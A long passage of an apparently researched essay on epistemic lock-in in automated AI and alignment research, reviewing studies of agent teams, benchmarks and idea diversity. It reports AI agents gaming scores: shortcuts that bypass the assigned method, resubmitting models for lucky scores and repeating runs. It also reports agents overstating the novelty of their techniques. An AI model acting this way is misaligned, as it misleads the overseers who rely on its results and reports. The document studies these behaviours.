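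AI reviewers could have a similar effect. Across 70 of Lange and colleagues' research runs, papers with better task scores tended to get better marks from an AI reviewer, with a correlation of 0.44. This is reasonable, since good results should make for good papers, but using those marks to decide what to fund next would work against a method that starts badly and improves quickly, like method B in the two-method calculation. A fixed limit on computing power also works against such methods. The SAE task allowed 60 minutes on two high-end GPUs for each round of experiments, so any approach that needed longer to show a benefit would have looked like a failure.

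Approval criteria can also steer agents away from the dominant method. Lange and colleagues asked agents to train image classifiers with Error Diffusion, an alternative to backpropagation, which is how nearly all neural networks learn. When the written criteria did not explicitly forbid backpropagation, the best program reached 96.9% accuracy but did not implement Error Diffusion. A single sentence forbidding backpropagation was apparently enough to move the agent to the less familiar method, and the best program then implemented Error Diffusion correctly and reached 97.6%.

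### How much preparation is tied to one method

Premise 1 holds that preparation is largely method-specific. The main kinds of asset differ a good deal:

| Asset | Useful to | Not useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAEs and SAE training code | Work on SAE features | Other interpretability methods |
| SAE benchmark suites | Comparisons between SAEs | Methods without sparse features, apart from the labelled texts |
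| Preference pairs and reward-model code | RLHF, DPO and close relatives | Methods that need reasons or internal evidence, apart from the prompts |
| Behavioural audits | Any method meant to change behaviour | Methods that explain a model without changing it |
| General training code | Almost any method that trains a model | Methods that involve no training |

SAE assets are the clearest case of method-specific preparation, and some are made for agents. In SAEScientist-Bench, an agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and writes test sentences to find the matching feature among 131,072 in an SAE. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features that experts had chosen. The answer must be the number of one feature, so if an agent noticed that a simple classifier detects Portuguese more reliably than any of the features, it could not submit the classifier.

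Sometimes the assumptions are less visible. *SynthSAEBench* constructs its activations so that every feature is a direction, which is one of the hypotheses behind SAEs. Researchers can use it to find SAE designs that fail even when the hypothesis is true. But because it doesn't test whether real language models fit the hypothesis, success on it is weak evidence that SAEs are the right approach.

Petri, a tool for behavioural audits, is much closer to being method-neutral. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes its three parts. An auditor model invents a scenario, with user messages and simulated tools, to try to bring out a behaviour such as sycophancy. The target model responds, and a judge model assesses the result. People choose what to look for by giving the auditor a short seed instruction. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026)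 counts 181 of these instructions in the Petri 2.0 release.

Petri doesn't depend on how developers trained the target, so it can compare a model trained with RLHF to one trained in a completely different way. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri has 38 default scoring dimensions, and its absolute scores are unstable but its relative scores are informative. Comparing methods requires relative scores. However, Petri is neutral only among methods that aim to change behaviour. Its scores don't reflect the value of a technique that detects deception from a model's activations, and they may be too high for a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

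General training code is also mostly neutral between methods. An agent can use the same PyTorch scripts to fine-tune a model on preferences, on written principles or on something nobody has tried yet. Much of what Hobbhahn recommends is neutral too, such as workflows that accept a new model on the day it appears and tests for collusion between models. Whether a project plan is neutral depends on how people write it. A plan to find out whether a model is hiding something leaves the method open, unlike a plan to improve SAE encoders.

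Premise 1 is true of most SAE assets, partly true of preference data, and mostly false of audits and general code. No one seems to have measured how much effort goes into each, so it is hard to defend the word "largely" for preparation as a whole. If about half of the work carries over to a new method, the two-method calculation suggests that the new method starts almost level with the old one.

That calculation assumes a test that can score both methods. Without one, the new method could start almost level with the old one and nobody would notice. A method-specific metric can therefore do more harm than you would expect from its share of the effort. A field with plenty of neutral code but only SAE metrics would still have this problem.

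### Evidence from science as a whole

The cases above are few, and most have no comparison group. Studies of how scientists use AI are far larger, though they test premise 2 less directly. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

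BERT, an older language model, was trained on titles and abstracts to recognise papers that used AI. The positive examples came from AI journals and conferences, and the negative ones were a random sample of other papers. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts per paper, and the model reached an F1 score of 0.875 against the majority label. It identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

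Hao and colleagues measured topical spread with a second language model, which turns each paper into a vector $p_i$ so that related papers lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 papers of each kind and calculated how far the most distant paper lay from the average position $c$:

$$\text{KE} = \max_i \|p_i - c\|$$

The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. A single unusual paper can determine this distance, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a separate entropy measure. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

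They also looked at whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. If $n$ papers cite it and there are $k$ citations among them, follow-on engagement is

$$\text{EG} = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

which is the share of possible citations that actually occur. It was 22% lower for papers that cited AI work. Hao and colleagues picture many researchers gathered around a few popular results without building on each other.

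A topic's share of AI papers correlated most strongly with how often its titles and abstracts mentioned "data" or "dataset". The correlation was 0.24 in the machine learning era up to 2014, 0.36 in the deep learning era that followed and 0.43 from 2023. The correlations with funding priorities and with a topic's earlier impact stayed below 0.1. This fits the idea that people apply AI where usable material already exists, as premise 2 would predict for agents with ready-made datasets. But word counts are a crude measure of data, and AI papers probably use those words more often than other papers do. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between topics. AI papers also covered a narrower range when Hao and colleagues compared topics with similar amounts of data, so something besides data must be involved.

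The study is also only indirect evidence about automated alignment research. It is observational, and scientists who use AI may differ in other ways from those who do not. Most of the AI it covers is older machine learning, such as support vector machines and image classifiers, which people applied to questions they had chosen themselves. Results for the years since 2023 are in the same direction but are based on less data. The study excludes computer science, and therefore nearly all alignment research.

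Ding and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from 1.1 million papers published between 2004 and 2024, including papers in computer science. They measure novelty in two ways, by whether a paper's references combine journals that are rarely cited together and by whether it introduces a phrase that later papers reuse. They also separate papers that apply an existing AI model as a tool from those that adapt a model to a particular problem and those that develop new AI methods. The table gives the difference from papers without AI, in percentage points, after adjusting for field, year and other factors.

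| | AI as a tool | Adapted AI | New AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top tenth for unusual references | +19.1 | +12.0 | +10.3 |
| Introduces a phrase that others reuse | +2.3 | +10.2 | +7.3 |

Ding and colleagues warn that the large figure for tools may mostly reflect which fields such papers have to cite. A paper that applies computer vision to cells must cite both computer science and biology, so its references look unusual whatever it finds. The figures for new phrases are harder to dismiss, and they show the greatest advantage for scientists who modified the model instead of using it as it was.

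The two studies can both be right, because one measures single papers and the other measures how far a group of papers spreads. A thousand papers that apply the same image classifier to different cells could each have unusual references and still be similar to one another. The spread of the group matters more for lock-in, because the field needs someone to be working on whichever method turns out better. Ding and colleagues' result suggests that tools are less confining when researchers alter them, and agents can alter code easily.

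Neither study varied the researchers' tools. To test premise 2 properly, someone would have to give the same agents the same alignment problem, supply ready-made SAE or RLHF code to only some of them, and compare what they propose. On present evidence, metrics have the clearest effect, because a metric specific to one method can exclude every alternative by definition. Starting code and past literature seem to influence where agents begin, but Claude's use of the 2010 paper shows they can look further when someone tells them to.

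## What automated researchers did in alignment experiments

Premise 3 is that automated researchers seldom abandon a method unless prompted. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 are directly relevant because researchers in both gave teams of agents an alignment problem and then sorted the agents' attempts by method.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat answers was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way to train the student to outperform the teacher.

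The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

A student's PGR is 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75, because it gained 15 of the possible 20 percentage points.

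Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. They had code for the published methods, a forum for sharing results, and a server that returned a PGR whenever they requested one.

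The comparison with human researchers was uneven, since the agents worked far more hours and could use the test score as a guide. Their best method still held up on new material. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the best human-tuned result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

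The agents' methods varied. One method searched the student's activations for a direction that separates true from false, and gave more weight to examples where the label from this direction matched the teacher's (PGR of 0.93). Another estimated how often the teacher mislabels each kind of example and corrected the labels accordingly (0.78). A third trained first on the examples where the teacher's confidence was highest (0.68). Agents also succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

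### With and without assigned directions

The human researchers contributed to this variety by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague direction before the start, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes another direction, to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model knows without labels. A second team of nine agents got no directions.

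To compare the teams, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, among them self-training, data filtering, loss functions and "other". They then calculated the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$ at a given moment. If all nine agents are in one family, $H$ is 0. If they are in nine different families, it is about 3.2 bits.

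The agents without directions soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions kept working on a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with higher scores. According to Anthropic, the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, which would put the team a little under 0.7.

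Of the results in the two studies, this one comes closest to lock-in. The undirected agents could have found a better method, because a team with the same model, tools and problem found one. But lock-in also requires that past investment kept them on their existing approach, and the evidence suggests a different cause. During development, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large set of specific ideas before running any experiments, and these were also heavily skewed towards self-training. Self-training may be what this model tends to think of first. In that case, the agents needed direction to look further, but not because of earlier preparation. The comparison also included only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

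*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) treats crowding as a problem that can arise just because many agents choose projects at the same time. It reports that a short set of instructions reduces duplicated projects.

Staying with a method after a bad result is often right. Wen and colleagues note that evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates ideas based only on their scores, may drop a whole direction because one run crashed on a bad setting. An agent can instead read the training log, fix the setting and try again.

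The same agents abandoned weak-to-strong supervision when they saw an easier way to get a high score. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to pick it and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers disqualified these entries, but nobody had prompted the agents to depart from the assigned approach. They seem to have been pursuing the score rather than any particular method. Such agents should switch to a better method once the score shows that it is better, but they have little reason to switch earlier.

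Scores from small models can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods, which corrects the teacher's labels, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, and they tested only this one idea. They also worry about dismissing methods too early, since approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. They would like to save the agents' records of failed experiments for later agents to search. This would prevent a lot of repeated work, but it could also lead later agents to reject methods that fail only on small models.

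### Ten alignment failures

The larger August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

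Four other agents began by surveying the literature. Each of the five then repeatedly read the survey and a leaderboard of results, searched the web, chose a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected any that had become measurably worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

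The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that a method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. Chen and colleagues were this strict because, when they scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap there but only 2% on a second benchmark, and widened the gap by 12% on a third. However, an unfamiliar method with one weak spot would have looked worthless on the leaderboard, even if it was otherwise promising.

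According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues tested further worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the Petri audits.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

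### One method per failure

Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, of which 56% were mainly supervised fine-tuning on example answers and 28% were preference optimization. For each failure, most methods were of the same kind. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. On jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning on safe answers with editing the activation direction linked to refusal.

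Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. The agents had plenty of it available, and every short paper had to cite at least five earlier works. But the rules also favored the same methods. Agents could not use answers from a stronger model, so 74% of the methods used the target model's own answers, which makes some form of self-training an obvious choice. Reinforcement learning was rare because it needs more than 30 minutes on one GPU. This nearly ruled out full RLHF but left room for DPO, a related method that needs less compute.

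Human researchers converged too, at least in the cases that allow a comparison. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as targets. AI judges scored novelty out of 100, giving the human ideas 36 and the agents' winner 39 on sycophancy, and 41 and 42 on power seeking. Outside alignment, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports a clearer difference, with agents' ideas more concentrated than human research.

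On two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization around the middle of the run, once it scored better. Nobody told them to switch, so premise 3 is too strong if "method" means a technique like these. But both techniques train the model on examples of good answers, and the same benchmarks could score both, so in Kuhn's terms the agents found a new way to solve the same puzzle.

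Chen and colleagues also ran teams that could not switch. They repeated the sycophancy run three times under tighter rules:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on published data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that pulls the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
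| Any training method | 26.4% |

The team in the second row proposed more methods than any other and came last. Varying the data could not make up for the wrong training objective. This result is a small measurement of the harm lock-in would do, though here a rule restricted the team, rather than accumulated investment. When the rules allowed the extra term, 84% of the methods that passed the capability checks used it. The agents did not have to discover the term, because their instructions listed it as permitted. Each row is a single run on one failure, and Chen and colleagues did not audit these models.

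### Breadth and progress

To track the spread of ideas over time, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families drawn from the literature on that failure, then computed the entropy over a moving window of 41 methods. They divided the result by its maximum, so that 1 means equal use of all families. Averaged across runs, the score stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly. With eight families, a team that divided its work equally among three of them would score about 0.5. Runs differed widely. Most settled on a single mechanism partway through, but those on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

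Breadth did not correlate with performance, but this does not prove that breadth is useless, because nobody varied it in these runs. Chen and colleagues infer that the exploratory phase is the productive one, because the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. This inference is doubtful. Their own figures show that breadth was nearly the same in the first quarter as later, so it can't explain why progress slowed, and almost any search finds its easiest gains first.

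Later in a run, the agents mostly refined their methods. The methods became more complex on all ten failures, but at the same stage of a run, more complex methods hardly scored better than simpler ones. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Some of the late refinement may have achieved less than the leaderboard suggested, since winning methods scored about the same as mid-leaderboard ones in a separate audit. For two failures, deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from four levels of the leaderboard on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

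This matters for premise 3 because the agents never saw the audit scores. If leaderboard scores keep rising after real behaviour has stopped improving, agents that follow those scores have no reason to change methods. Eight audited methods are too few to show whether this happened. The small models may simply have been near the limit of what they could learn, as Chen and colleagues also suggest.

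### Attempts to widen the search

Agents given a human researcher's written method scored about as well as agents that chose their own direction, with 30 runs in each group. The agents given a method were told to implement it faithfully, improve it, and drop it if another approach clearly did better after a fair trial.

A second experiment, on jailbreaks, compared teams of five agents that were given no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, with seven runs of each. Teams with five ideas started with more varied methods (1.9 bits of entropy, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though not by a reliable margin.

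Assigned directions helped a great deal in the April study, but the agents there stayed spread out, and in August they did not. The August result therefore shows that different starting points are not enough, but leaves open whether lasting breadth would have helped. The kind of guidance may explain part of the difference, since the August agents received complete methods rather than vague directions like those given in April. Wen and colleagues had themselves found that committing agents to specific ideas in advance worked much worse. The August agents also began every round in a fresh session by reading the leaderboard, which draws attention to whatever is winning. Alternatively, one family of methods may be best for jailbreaks on a model of this size, in which case the agents were right to converge on it.

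Chen and colleagues had more success with a novelty filter. In two extra runs, an agent could train a method only if an AI judge with web access rated the method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. After a rejection, the agent could try again any number of times.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
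| Benchmark score with filter | Higher | About the same |
| Petri audit with filter | Worse, barely safer than the untrained model | Much safer |

The agents could come up with less conventional methods, but mostly didn't without the filter. On power seeking, the filtered run produced a method that did as well on the benchmarks as the one from the ordinary search, and far better in the audit. On sycophancy, the novel method beat the conventional one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit. One filtered run per failure is too few to tell which outcome is typical.

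The filter also cannot detect when proposals that each count as novel all follow a few templates, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, because it compares each proposal with published work and not with the other proposals. Neither winner scored above 80, the range the judge's scale reserves for mechanisms with no close counterpart in the literature.

If the literature causes the convergence, agents without a literature review should choose more varied methods. Chen and colleagues removed the review in one sycophancy experiment, but they compared only the scores. Among agents without internet access, those with a review prepared in advance closed 29.4% of the gap and those without one closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under identical conditions differed by more than these two did. If the difference is real, withholding the literature to increase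 diversity would make it harder for agents to find good methods.

### How much the experiments fixed in advance

A figure like 98% is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it appears, because the agents had little room to do anything else. Every entry in the August study had to be a version of the target model, made in about half an hour on one GPU and scored on benchmarks chosen by people. An agent could not propose a different way of pretraining or a separate system to monitor the model, nor could it conclude that a benchmark measured the wrong thing. These rules settled much of the paradigm before the agents started. The April agents could use a wider range of methods, but they too had a fixed problem and a single score.

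The measure of diversity has a related weakness. In August, Claude assigned every method to a family taken from existing literature, so a new kind of method would have been placed in the family it most resembled, and the entropy would not have shown that it was new. The April list at least had a category for "other". *Beneath the Diff* (2026), which uses a similar measure on agents that edit research code, finds the same narrowing with coarser and finer categories and with human labels. The narrowing is therefore less likely to be an artefact of how finely the known methods are divided, but a finer list of those methods would still have no category for a new kind.

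Agents would also converge if they had found the best method. If the best way to reduce a small model's sycophancy is to train it on its own better answers, 98% is about the right share for that method. The agents plausibly missed a better method within their reach in only two cases, the undirected team in April and the unfiltered run on power seeking. In both, a vague suggestion or a filter was enough to get agents to something better, so whatever kept them from it was weak. Premise 3 looks about right if it means that agents seldom broaden their search unprompted, but it is wrong about moves between known techniques when one scores better. Neither experiment could show whether agents would leave a paradigm.

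In the experiment closest to the intended use of automated researchers, people kept full control of the training method. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. To limit the resources each test needed, they let Sonnet create training data but not propose training methods. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

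Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to appear only when models work on their own for days, so each test would require a long run. Agents could then try far fewer ideas than the hundreds they tried in these experiments. An agent willing to abandon a method may still keep it if testing another would use most of its budget.

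## Whether AI agents find new methods in other research

Other researchers, mostly in machine learning, have given agents more freedom than the alignment experiments did. Their results are relevant to three abilities that premise 3 tends to treat as one: solving a problem someone else has set, inventing a method, and deciding that a field should replace its current method. An agent could be excellent at solving set problems and still never conclude that its field needs a different method.

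### Problems that someone else has set

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports 153 runs with 18 models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a script that needs 3,290 steps to reach a fixed loss. The human record is 2,600, so an agent that gets down to $s$ steps has closed

$$\frac{3290 - s}{3290 - 2600}$$

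of the gap. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, which is 81.7%. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, closed 53.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%. The agents had no internet access, though they knew that a better method existed.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published ones, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer or averaging the weights near the end of training. Almost every model found the same ideas, but they differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models retested them. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after the rest of the recipe had changed. The best agents also drop parts of a solution, including parts that once helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that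 had produced an earlier record, because a later change had made them useless.

If known ideas can close four fifths of the gap, the speedrun is a weak test of invention. Results also depend a lot on the set-up. Prime Intellect cites Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight GPUs and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. That benchmark uses a different version of the speedrun, and Fable 5 had three times as long, so the two figures aren't evidence of a trend.

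Mathematics has much harder set problems, and in 2026 AI solved some of them, including major ones that mathematicians had long failed to solve. This is strong evidence that AI can do more than refine what people have already done. When experts have tried the standard techniques on a problem for decades, a proof probably needs something they had not thought of. An unfamiliar approach is also at no disadvantage once it works, because a valid proof counts whatever method it uses, and a computer can check it.

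Until a new approach works, there is usually no score to guide the research, so someone has to judge which approach is worth pursuing. If a mathematician chose the approach, the proof shows that AI can carry out a difficult approach to completion. If the AI chose it and it was new, the proof is also evidence of invention. Either way, the AI did not have to decide whether the problem was worth solving. Alignment researchers also have no equivalent of a proof checker, so an agent with a new alignment method may be unable to show that it works.

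### Matching an invention the agent has not seen

A more direct test of invention is to ask agents for a method as good as one that people recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

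On a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and part of the gain came from repeating near-identical runs until one scored well by chance. After Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and removed the lucky repeats, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

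Both models presented their techniques as more novel and more useful than they were. Their reasoning shows that they knew the repeated runs would inflate the scores. Such overstatement is a particular problem for people worried about lock-in, because someone reading only the write-ups would think that agents were finding new methods when they were repackaging old ones.

By the time Owen and Bye published, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several negative experiments. No model matched the original result, and in a separate experiment Fable 5 could not do so even when given the text of the paper.

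SDPO looked worse at first than it was, like method B in the two-method calculation. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO despite apparently knowing of it. An agent that had just invented the method would have had even less reason to persist with it. However, this tests only one invention, and most human researchers would not have come up with SDPO in 3,000 GPU-hours either.

Older tests found the same unreliability, with an occasional striking success. *ResearchGym* (2026) withholds a published paper's method from an agent and scores the agent's own solution with the paper's evaluation scripts. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the starting baselines in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human solution, on a task from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. If every run had an independent one-in-15 chance of success, 45 runs would give a better than 95% chance of at least one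 success. This estimate is too optimistic for most problems, because the 15 runs covered five tasks and the agent succeeded on only one of them. Still, a low success rate matters less when it is practical to make many attempts and a test can identify the good ones.

*InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and science tasks, scores novelty separately from performance. Some agents took novel approaches, but these were too fragile to improve performance much. A research loop that keeps only changes that raise the score would have discarded these approaches, which may partly explain why such loops produce few new methods. Other agents seem to have had fewer new ideas. *InnovatorBench*, which tested models from 2025 on 20 research tasks, found them impatient and too reliant on template-based reasoning.

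### Whether agents abandon a failing project

In all of these tests, someone had decided in advance what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more of that decision to the agents. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data are too different for a tabular data model to handle.

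One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if for a top conference. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, from literature reviews to hundreds of experiments, and the graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the ones the graders had started with.

The agents dropped ideas too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on data shifts considered six approaches to building a detector and ruled them all out within 14 hours, based on small experiments and artificial data. It then spent most of the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen,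 who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

But neither agent abandoned its project and started again. Each could request reviews from a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have launched new subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and they finished with over half of the money for model use unspent.

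Kirgis and colleagues also gave the data-shift question to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of its effort exploring different hypotheses and scaled one up only when the money was nearly gone. It explored for longer than the Claude agent but also ended with a negative result and no novel contribution.

This is the best evidence for premise 3 outside alignment. Some of the paper's coauthors call the failure "epistemic lock-in", while others see poor judgement or a lack of creativity. It is hardly lock-in in the economists' sense, because the agents had invested only a few hours and nobody had given them tools for one particular approach. So agents can get stuck without any preparation, and the experiment does not show whether preparation would make this worse.

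The instructions may have contributed to one agent presenting its failure as a negative finding, because they required each agent to produce a paper and gave it no option to report that it had failed. Written project plans for automated researchers could have the same effect if they require a result without specifying when to stop.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team had also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon, which could have biased their reading of the logs. In their shorter account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they would like people who disagree to help run future tests.

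The agents in Prime Intellect's runs went back to discarded ideas, but those studied by Kirgis and colleagues did not. The models differed, and so did the feedback. On the speedrun, an agent gets a number after each training run and can see whether an old idea has become useful. An agent whose draft is rejected gets a list of objections and has to work out which of them mean that the whole approach is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues report that their agents gave these fatal objections about as much weight as the minor ones. Alignment research often provides this second kind of feedback.

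### How widely agents' ideas spread

A single agent that sticks to one approach does little harm if other agents choose different ones. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IdeaTaste* with more than 90,000 research proposals. They gave agents literature up to 2025, had them propose new research, and compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. The test covered six language models and four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (models that predict how an environment will change).

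To measure diversity, a language model breaks each proposal $d$ into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It then compares them with those of the most similar proposals in the same set $A$. If at least one of these shares part $i$, then $m_i(d)$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{d \in A} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(d)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

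where the weight $w_i$ is larger for parts that human papers seldom share. Proposals with nothing in common would score 100%. The table gives the results for two of the models, with and without an assigned topic for each agent.

| Area | Qwen3.8, no topic | Qwen3.8, topic | K2 Horizon, no topic | K2 Horizon, topic | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 32% | 74% | 49% | 83% | 85% |
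| Code generation | 46% | 67% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| World models | 37% | 66% | 66% | 80% | 84% |
| Automated research | 18% | 59% | 38% | 80% | 88% |

Without assigned topics, agents repeated one another far more than human researchers did. The difference is probably larger than it looks, because each set of agent proposals contained 300, while the human sets contained between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, so a human paper had many more chances to resemble another. Assigning topics removed much of the gap. This fits the April alignment experiment, where vague directions kept the agents' ideas different, though here each agent wrote only one proposal and never had to keep to its direction while others were getting better scores.

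Information about crowding did not have this effect. Some agents received a list of the most common tasks and methods in their area, with the share of papers on each. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the list lowered diversity in three of the four areas. Without an assignment, the agents apparently drew similar conclusions from the same list.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many of the human ideas the agents anticipated. The 2026 papers match one another on 11% to 14% of their parts, by weight. Agents averaged 18% of that level, or roughly 2% of the parts. They came much closer to the human level on which problems to study than on how to approach them. Sets of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

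An agent with a low match score can still be original. If it proposed a better method than anyone published in 2026, it would get no credit for it, and if a field's dominant method were poor, agents that kept to that method would score highest. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

These ratings come from a second part of the study, in which 11 reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. Proposals that matched no human paper scored about the same overall as those that matched one (38 against 39), but reviewers rated the unmatched proposals less likely to succeed (47 against 54). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions rather than opportunities that people had overlooked.

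That conclusion is reasonable for the average proposal. But a field needs only a few good departures from its current methods, and an average over 48 unmatched proposals is weak evidence about the best ones. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, and reviewers trained in the current methods may underrate proposals that break with them. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as written by AI.

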